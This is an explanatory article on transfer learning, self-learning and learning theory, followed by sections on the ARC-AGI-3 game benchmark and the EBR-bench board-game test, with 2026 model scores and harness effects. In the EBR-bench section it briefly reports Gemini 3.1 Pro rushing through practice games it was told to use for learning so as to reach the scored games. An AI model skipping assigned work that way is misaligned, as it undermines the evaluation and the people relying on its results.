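# Limits of transfer and self-learning in general AI systems

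## Transfer, self-learning and what theory guarantees on new problems

Transfer is the use of what one learned on one problem to do another. For example, someone who can ride a bicycle already has a sense of balance, and so learns to ride a motorcycle sooner than someone who never cycled. Machine learning, in which programs derive their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules, also relies heavily on transfer. A language model such as ChatGPT learns from an enormous body of text and then receives requests that don't exactly match anything in it. Builders of "general" AI systems hope that transfer will cover most of what users ask, and that the system will handle much of the rest by continuing to learn on its own. How well this works depends on the new problem and on what people have checked about it.

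### Basic terms

Negative transfer occurs when old knowledge makes performance on a new problem worse than it would have been without it. For example, a British pedestrian in Paris who looks only to the right before crossing is in more danger than a visitor without that habit who looks both ways. Psychologists have produced the effect in laboratory experiments, and something like it occurs in language models. According to the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* by the AI researcher François Chollet, for a few months after its release ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the internet, and ChatGPT gave the memorised answer whatever the numbers were. Showing that this was negative transfer would require a comparison with a model that had never met the riddle. Machine-learning researchers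 also use the term for what can happen when one network trains on several tasks at once. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) describe tasks that compete for the network's capacity or pull its training in conflicting directions.

A system's training distribution is the range of situations it learned from and how often each occurred. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the one the system now faces. For example, a driver who learned a city's traffic on weekday mornings faces a mild shift on a Sunday, when the streets are the same but jams are rarer and cyclists more common.

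An unproven problem is one where no test has yet shown that the knowledge being applied holds. If a baker moves from the coast to a mountain town with a bread recipe that has worked for years, bread at that altitude is an unproven problem for the recipe until the first loaf comes out of the oven. The recipe may work perfectly well, because the term describes only the state of the evidence. Treating a long record on the coast as a record in the mountains causes a lot of trouble.

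Self-learning means improving from one's own attempts or outputs, without new answers supplied by people. A basketball player who practises free throws alone is self-learning, and can see which shots go in. A beginner who practises the pronunciation of a foreign language alone is also self-learning, but has no similar way to spot mistakes and may make them habitual. The basketball player has a verifier, which is a procedure for checking whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a game's score.

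### Three ways to adapt

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, computes its output from its input using a very large set of numbers called weights. After training has set the weights, the system can still adapt to a new problem in three ways.

In-context learning is the least resource-intensive way for a model to adapt. The model uses examples or notes in its input, and its weights don't change. A clerk might paste in four complaint letters, each labelled with the department that should handle it, and then a fifth without a label. The model applies the pattern of the four to the fifth. The adaptation lasts only while the examples are in the input. Whether the model learns anything new this way is disputed. Chollet argues in *Deep Learning with Python* that the examples only help the model retrieve a small text-processing routine it memorised during training,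 which it then reapplies. On this view, the model can't solve a problem that has no counterpart in its training data. His evidence runs up to 2025, so it doesn't show whether the claim holds for the models of late 2026.

Further training updates the model's weights, and the change lasts. The usual procedure, gradient descent, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. Engineers can also do this during a test by briefly training the model on the few worked examples that come with a puzzle, which is called test-time training. Lasting changes are useful but risky, because the weights that change to suit a new problem may be the ones that handled an old one. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after deployment without losing what it learned before, has to overcome this problem.

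The third route is search with a verifier, in which the system generates many candidate answers and keeps one that passes a check. This suits Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows three or four pairs of grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A system can write short programs, run each one on the example pairs and discard any that get a pair wrong. In principle it could test every possible program this way, but that would take too much computation. A program that reproduces every example may also fail on the new grid, because the verifier checks only the examples.

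Results on the ARC puzzles give some idea of how much models gain from adapting during the test. According to the textbook, language models grew roughly 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, and without such adaptation their score on the first version of the puzzles rose from zero to around 10%. Every top entry in the 2024 ARC competition trained or searched during the test. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, which spends a lot of computation on reasoning before it answers. It scored 76% at about $200 per task and 88% at more than $20,000 per task. OpenAI had also trained o3 differently from the older models, so search doesn't explain the whole jump.

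### Three views of general intelligence

Those prices matter to Chollet because he built ARC to go with a definition of intelligence based on efficiency. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given its priors (built-in knowledge), its experience, and the difficulty of generalizing to those tasks. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that nobody disclosed in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

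On this view, skill alone does not show intelligence, because engineers can produce it with enough data. Chollet's example is a table that stores situations with good responses and answers each new situation with the response stored for the most similar old one. Given unlimited stored play, such a table could master any video game, but it would still have almost no power to generalize. His formal set-up therefore separates the learner from what it produces. An "intelligent system" practises on a task and outputs a frozen "skill program". The evaluation then scores the skill program on new situations, without the learner's involvement. Comparing that score with the priors and practice that went in shows how well the learner turned them into skill.

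Chollet also grades generalization by how far it reaches. Local generalization covers new cases of a familiar kind, such as an unseen photograph for a program that has learned to tell cats from dogs. Broad generalization covers a whole domain, including situations the system's designers did not foresee, as with a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before, and in 2019 Chollet found it only in living creatures. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games released in 2026, is the latest test built on his view. He considers even humans general only in a limited sense. For example, people find nearly the shortest possible route through a small number of points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest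 point next.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, the answering speaker agrees that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition allows for this doubt, since he offers it as a useful definition for research, among many that may be valid.

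Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but drop the word "general". They argue that people seem general only because they judge by human standards and cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, yet programs that are not especially hard to write beat him easily. They propose replacing artificial general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

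Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to the premise. They say the argument confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that under real constraints people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, since the first is about what a brain could do without limits and the second is about what it can do within them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "general" means. The Carlsen example supports Goldfeder and colleagues less than they want, because it shows that human skill at chess has a low ceiling but doesn't show how many kinds of task a person can take up.

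A more practical weakness of their measure is that speed of adaptation alone gives a high score to a system that already has most of the answer. A program that has already learned a thousand similar games will learn the next one quickly, and Chollet's definition is meant to discount that head start. Goldfeder and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave open which tasks count as useful.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel focus their criticism on which tasks should count toward intelligence, and how much. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are a great many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any formula that reduces them to a single number will have an equally plausible rival that ranks the same systems differently.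 They therefore reject the idea of a single scale running from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it is superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and shows real insight alongside errors few humans would make.

It follows that a bizarre failure on one task does not show that a system lacks broad ability, just as optical illusions do not show that people cannot see. Nor does a high score on an IQ test show that a system has the other abilities that tend to accompany such scores in people. This seems right, but how much information is lost in a single score depends on how strongly abilities correlate in actual AI systems, which is a question for measurement, not philosophical argument. The argument is also closer to Chollet's view than it first appears, since his formalism includes an explicit function that assigns a value to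 skill at each task, and he calls that choice subjective.

### A ceiling on error

None of these views gives anyone a licence to read performance on an unfamiliar problem off a score on familiar ones. In one simple setting, mathematics can at least limit the damage. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered programs that sort inputs into two classes. Their running example is a spam filter that learned from the mail of existing users (the source) and now has to serve a new user (the target). The filter's target error, meaning the share of the new user's messages it misjudges, obeys this inequality:

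$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $h$ is the filter's rule, chosen from the class of rules available to the learner, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error on the source. The term $d(S,T)$ measures the divergence between the two bodies of mail. Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of source messages and some fraction of target messages, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs of rules. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves. That rule is $h^*$.

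The proof is short. If the filter misclassifies one of the new user's messages, then either $h^*$ misclassifies it too or the two rules disagree about it. So the filter's target error is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two rules disagree on target mail. By definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source mail by at most half the divergence. On source mail, the rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The filter's target error is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus $\lambda$, which is the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$. The published theorem has one more term because the divergence is estimated from a finite number of messages. This term shrinks as the samples grow.

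Suppose the filter misjudges 2% of the existing users' mail, half the divergence is 0.10, and the lowest joint error of any rule in the class is 0.01. Then the target error is at most 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.13. If the lowest joint error is instead 0.40, perhaps because the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else reports as junk, the bound rises to 0.52, which is above the 0.50 error expected from tossing a coin.

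These two cases can look identical from the outside. Engineers can estimate the divergence using only unlabelled mail, meaning messages that nobody has marked as spam or not spam. Ben-David and colleagues describe the basic method, which is to tag every source message 0 and every target message 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier can barely separate them, the divergence is small for that class of rules. The lowest joint error includes errors on the target, and counting those requires right answers from the target, so it remains unknown while a problem is unproven.

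The inequality only sets an upper limit on the target error. In the first case, any target error from 0 to 0.13 is consistent with it. If half the divergence were 0.60 instead of 0.10, the ceiling would be 0.63, and the filter might still make no mistakes for the new user. A high ceiling guarantees little, but it does not imply that the filter will fail. In the second case, however, the target error must be at least 0.38, because the smallest joint error that any rule in the class can reach is 0.40 and the filter's source error is only 0.02. This floor follows from the definition of $\lambda$, and again nobody could find it without target answers.

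In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that no learner, however clever, can guarantee success from source answers and unlabelled target inputs alone unless the divergence and the joint error are both small. In one of their constructions, points lie at equal steps along a line. Every second point belongs to the source and has the answer 0, while the points in between belong to the target and have the answer 1. The learner may use any rule that answers 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. As the steps get finer, the two sets of inputs become almost impossible to tell apart with such rules, and the divergence goes to zero. Yet the best rule for the source answers 0 everywhere and is wrong on practically the whole target. The construction also satisfies "covariate shift", a popular assumption that a given input has the same right answer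 in both domains, but only because no input occurs in both.

By comparison, it helps a lot if the new user marks a few messages by hand. The learner then minimizes a weighted average of target and source error, with weight $\alpha$ on the target and $1-\alpha$ on the source. Ben-David and colleagues show that this average differs from the true target error by at most $(1-\alpha)$ times the sum of the last two terms of the bound. In the bad case above, equal weights halve that maximum difference from 0.50 to 0.25. But a few hand-marked messages are a noisy sample, so setting $\alpha$ to 1 and ignoring the old mail is not always wise.

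It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. The theorem concerns two-way classification and a class of rules of limited richness. A huge network can represent so many rules that, for any two bodies of text, some pair of rules will probably disagree much more often on one than on the other, which makes the ceiling too high to be useful. The point about the last term holds regardless of the network's size.

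### No free lunch

The same difficulty arises more generally, even within a single domain, when a learner meets inputs it has not seen. Suppose that after training, two unseen inputs remain, A and B, each with a true label of 0 or 1. Four labellings are possible, and all four are consistent with the training data. The table shows the number of mistakes made by two learners, one that answers 0 for both inputs and one that answers 0 for A and 1 for B.

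| True labels of A and B | Mistakes when the learner answers 0, 0 | Mistakes when the learner answers 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If the four labellings are equally likely, any learner, including these, gets one of the two inputs wrong on average. David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996 in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely speaking, if only errors outside the training set count, then for any two learning methods, the first does better under as many possible truths as the second does. For example, cross-validation picks the method that does best on held-out examples, yet averaged over all possible truths it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that does worst.

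Search does no better. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) showed that an algorithm's gains on one class of problems are offset by losses on the rest. A perfect verifier does not change this, because it can recognise a right answer only once the search has reached one, and no search order is better than another over all possible problems.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* objects that real problems are not spread evenly over all possibilities. The universe has particular laws of physics, so the tasks that arise in it are a special selection, and humans learn so quickly because their innate assumptions suit that selection. Uneven probabilities also give one learner in the table an advantage. If the labelling 0, 0 has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the learner that answers 0, 0 makes 0.4 mistakes on average, while its rival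 still makes 1.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that the even spread is only a mathematical device, but denies that knowing the world is uneven is enough to choose a method. Suppose that, in the table, 0, 0 and 1, 1 have probability 0.4 each and the other two labellings 0.1 each. A and B then usually share a label, yet every possible pair of answers still makes exactly one mistake on average. To do better, a learner needs assumptions that match the particular way in which the world is uneven, and Wolpert's mathematics expresses performance as a measure of that match. Researchers who trust a method on unseen cases are therefore betting on a match, whether or not they have said what it is. Wolpert grants that nobody seriously disputes some of these bets. He knows of no scientist who would choose anti-cross-validation, although no one has managed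 to write down the assumption that rules it out.

The theorem is therefore a weak argument against broad AI. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue that a general system is infeasible. The argument works against a system meant to excel at every computable task, but not against one meant to handle the tasks people actually have, which may share enough structure for a single set of assumptions to serve them all. They also argue that finite energy spread over more tasks leaves less for each. That does apply to the second kind of system, but it is an argument about limited resources, and how much a system gives up for breadth has to be measured.

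## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 short computer games that come without instructions. It measures how quickly a person or an AI system can work out an unfamiliar game and win it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the ARC tests, released it in March 2026. At the time, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By September, a model had scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% under conditions that let it remember more of its own thinking.

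### The games

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, the actions can include up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves while the player thinks, so reflexes don't matter. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. At launch, the prompt for AI models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest was about how to submit a move.

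Suppose the screen shows a blue square, some grey bars and a yellow ring. The player presses a key and the square moves left. Another key lengthens a bar, and the square can't pass through the bar. After a few tries the square lands on the ring and a new level appears, so reaching the ring was probably the goal. The first level is easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

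The designers wanted to test learning, so they tried to limit how much prior knowledge players could use. The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry, the idea that objects persist and collide, and the idea that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, or conventions like green for "go". The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

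Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a yearly competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. The model scores below are for the semi-private games unless noted.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person solves all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) ended in a complete win. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)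 estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games. Neither figure supports the newsletter writer Alberto's claim, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that people reliably score above 90%.

### Scoring by number of actions

For each level that an AI system completes, the foundation compares the number of actions the system took, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$. The baseline is the median among first-time players who completed that level. The score for the level is

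$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 squared, or 25%. The squaring is meant to penalize trial and error. Without it, an AI that took twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%. An AI that took 100 actions would have a ratio of 0.1 and a score of 1%, but this wouldn't happen in an official run, because the foundation stops the AI at five times the human count, which here is 50 actions.

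The text of the paper and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15 as the maximum score on a level, but the printed formula squares that number, which allows a score of up to 1.32. The discrepancy only affects levels on which the AI beats the human baseline.

A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

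Under this scoring, an AI that matches the human baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. An AI that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25%. A score of 7.8% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 7.8% of the games, since it could have finished many more of them inefficiently.

Only actions that change the game count toward the score, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering it. In terms of Chollet's definition of intelligence, the score penalizes experience within the game but not prior knowledge. The benchmark relies on the games being novel to keep prior knowledge from giving a system an advantage.

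### Scores during 2026

The best scores under the foundation's standard conditions rose as follows.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% |

The Opus 5 result comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). It may understate the model's ability, because the foundation had time to test only one reasoning setting. The last figure is less certain than the others because it comes from a news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

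The default prompt also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5%, mentions a new one that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward. Since notes turned out to matter a lot, scores from before and after that change aren't strictly comparable.

The improvement was also far from universal. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on the first set of ARC puzzles and 81.7% on the second, but at 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three tests in October. The older puzzles present all the evidence at once, whereas players of the games have to act to gather it. What the two models had learned about finding rules in grids helped them little when they had to do this.

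### How Astra played

Each time it moved, Astra could write notes to itself for later turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned a game into a compact code of its own. In a game with extendable coloured parts, one of its plans read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Another note recorded which cell to click for each operation. In a different game, the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gave the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction. Astra's notes were more precise and contained more information than similar notes written by earlier models.

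Notes like these let a model plan without making moves in the game. Once it has written down that one click rotates the board and another lengthens a bar, it can work out a sequence of ten moves before playing any of them. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it wrote equations for the reflections in one of the games.

In one run with the more generous memory arrangement, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even in games it could solve. The foundation found instead that the best models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

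The foundation also tried Astra with a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the movements of patrols. It wrote another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Human testers had no such tools, so this run can't be fairly compared with theirs, but it shows the same habit of building a model of the game and correcting it.

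### Memory and reasoning

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software around the model that controls its input, memory and available actions. A language model has no memory of its own between requests, so the only information it has about the previous turn is what the harness puts back into its input.

A model typically reasons privately at length before choosing a move. The foundation's Standard harness discards this reasoning after every move but keeps the notes the model wrote in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the record gets too long, it summarizes the older part, which OpenAI calls compaction.

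OpenAI had already criticized the standard setup in July, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

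The foundation ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it moves.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the better memory and reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%. With the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, it scored 62.7%. The same model produced both results, so the lower score must have come from losing track of the rules it had worked out, not from an inability to work them out. Extra reasoning helped under the Standard harness, presumably because the model could partly reconstruct what it had lost, but the maximum-reasoning run cost about $26,000, compared with about $19,000 for the 99.9% run.

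In the table, Astra unexpectedly did worse under the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. A possible reason is that the harness discards private reasoning but keeps visible replies, where a model without private reasoning does its thinking. It is also unclear how much of the overall gain comes from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction, because neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has published separate scores for the two.

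Deciding what to write down is itself a skill, and models differ in it, so it would be too simple to treat 99.9% as Astra's reasoning score and attribute the rest to memory. The ranking of models also depends on the harness. According to Faisal, OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 beat it under the Standard harness with 81.2%, although ARC Prize lists Fable's best result as 97.72%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 97.5% with an adapter to 49.8% with the Standard harness.

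The Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because those in the test centre remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. After OpenAI complained, Chollet accepted that general settings available to all users are legitimate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still rules out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

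Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a third kind of game. The knowledge people had put into the harness helped on one game but not the other, and nobody could have known which without running the test.

### Did developers train for the test?

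Astra's weights did not change during the games, unlike those of systems that trained on each of the earlier ARC puzzles during the test. It adapted using only the information in its input. This challenges Chollet's claim that in-context learning only retrieves routines memorised in training. If he is right, the stored routines must be general enough to handle games the designers kept secret. Alternatively, Astra may have practised on many similar games.

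Something like this probably happened with the earlier puzzles. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, little in the real test would be new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* reports one piece of evidence for this, from Google's Gemini 3. The puzzles reach the model as grids of numbers, and the foundation's prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour. Gemini still named the colours correctly in its reasoning.

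Doubts about ARC-AGI-3 began with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The foundation attributed the model's jump in performance to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move when a game used common mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

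We would expect this pattern if Opus 5 had trained on games of a particular kind. Ning interprets it that way, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. The pattern also looks a little like negative transfer, since a model trained on familiar rules may be slow to adapt when they don't apply, but a single game on which Opus 5 did worse is weak evidence for this.

Systems built specifically for these games can do well. In a 2025 preview of the test, the company Tufa Labs won with 12.58% using a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. Its system for the 2026 competition reached 72.56%, according to Faisal. Such scores are weak evidence of general ability, so the foundation keeps them off its official list. It has no comparable way to correct for what a company did when training its models.

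Besides preparation, the input format may also affect the scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text instead of grids. In this form, people no longer had an advantage over AI in the number of steps, so some of the original gap may have come from the difficulty of reading a picture written out as thousands of numbers. The foundation disagrees, and points out that Opus 4.6 could win some games from the same grids once it had the right harness. That shows the model could read the grids, but reading them may still have been a handicap. The text versions also weren't exact copies, because some of the games are spatial by nature.

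None of this evidence is directly about Astra. Its near-perfect score is on 55 hidden games whose mechanics mostly differ from the public ones, so memorising the public set would not have been enough. If Astra trained on thousands of lookalikes, it still transferred something to games it hadn't seen, but those games would have been more similar to its training than the score suggests. Its ability to learn really different kinds of games would remain unproven.

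### The dispute over AGI

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9% and describes the test as saturated. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on that score, although the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software.

We can't conclude much about Astra from the gap between the two scores. The adapter contained no knowledge of the games and provided the kind of memory that OpenAI's customers get in its products. A person who couldn't remember the reasons for their last move would also play badly. The better objection is that even a score of 100%, fairly earned, would be weak evidence for general intelligence.

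ARC Prize itself calls Astra a step change and says it has passed human parity in action efficiency, but does "not claim" that Astra is AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and a player can test a guess about a rule once and rely on the answer. They are also closed-ended, with a fixed goal for each level and a signal when the player reaches it. Someone starting a new job or trying to settle a family quarrel doesn't have these advantages.

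The two sides also define AGI differently. The foundation defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's definition is about economically valuable work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. A score on puzzle games is relevant to the foundation's definition, though it covers only one narrow group of skills, and is mostly irrelevant to OpenAI's. The efficiency comparison with humans also changes when it is measured in dollars. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

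Models had some success with commercial video games, which are less bounded, even when they were failing at ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the official 7.8% score, had finished Pokémon FireRed and beaten a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. These games are much longer and more complicated than anything in ARC-AGI-3, but also much more familiar. Players have written about FireRed for two decades, and Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel that explains its cards in plain English, so a model can make a lot of progress in them using transferred knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 removes most of that help, but its games take place on a small grid. Neither kind of game shows what a model would do in a world that is both large and unfamiliar.

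The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal expects in the first quarter of 2027. It is supposed to test whether systems can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't measure how much a model gains from playing the same game repeatedly, as Astra did with the card game Earthborne Rangers, because it measures only a player's first encounter with each game.

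## Earthborne Rangers: learning from repeated attempts at one game

EBR-bench tests whether AI models get better at a task with practice. A model plays the board game Earthborne Rangers many times in a row, can take notes, and is scored only on its last games. In July 2026, the best models did no better after thirty games than at the start. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more of the game's 21 objectives when it had ten games instead of two.

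### How the test works

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the institute chose an obscure game so that models were unlikely to have memorized it in training. The institute also wanted a game that uses cards and text, because many models are still weak at reading pictures, and that requires long-term planning. The player explores a wilderness, gets past animals and obstacles, and pursues objectives. The test covers only the first five in-game days of a campaign that can last 25. Those five days take an experienced person two to four hours to play, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

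The model starts with a short version of the rules and can look up the full rulebook, any card and the map. The 21 objectives are a mix of missions, rewards and notable events, and the model has to discover them itself. In the current version of the test, it plays ten games. Its instructions say that the first eight are for exploring and learning and that only the last two count. Its final score is the better of those two results.

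The model's weights don't change between games. Ten games produce far more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness compacts the record into summaries several times per game, by default at 250,000 tokens (word fragments). Summaries lose details, so the model also has a folder for notes. For example, the model might lose half a day to a predator that it could have driven off with a card that takes few resources to play. It can use that lesson in the next game if it writes it down, but otherwise the lesson will probably disappear at a later compaction. This is in-context learning over many hours, and it depends on what the model keeps.

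### Flat scores in July 2026

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gave the first results. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten or thirty games in a row, and only the last fifth counted. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started with higher scores. Epoch guessed that a human beginner would complete between zero and eight objectives in a first game, so by that estimate the models didn't play badly for beginners.

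The main tactical weakness was in handling fatigue. In Earthborne Rangers, the player's deck also serves as a health bar and a clock. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Good players therefore use some of their cards to neutralize threats, which gives them more rounds to pursue objectives.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
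| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

These figures fit a deck of 24 cards from which the player also draws one card per round. At 0.6 fatigue per round, the player uses 1.6 cards each round, so the day lasts 15 rounds. At 2.1 fatigue, the player uses 3.1 cards, and the day lasts fewer than eight. The models got about half as many rounds as the expert because they often pursued objectives while threats were still active. A note to deal with threats first might have prevented much of this, but the models' basic tactics didn't improve with practice.

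The models also experimented little. Players build a deck before each game, and Epoch estimates that the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Players choose among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, giving 32 basic deck types. In a thirty-game run, a player could try 24 of these types before the scored games. Each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and some used only one type throughout practice. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice games 21 to 24 as fast as it could, to get to the scored games.

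Flat scores could mean that the models failed to discover useful lessons, failed to write them down, or failed to apply them. To see whether good notes would help, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With the guide, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Since they no longer had to discover lessons or write them down, the small gain suggested that they were also bad at applying advice.

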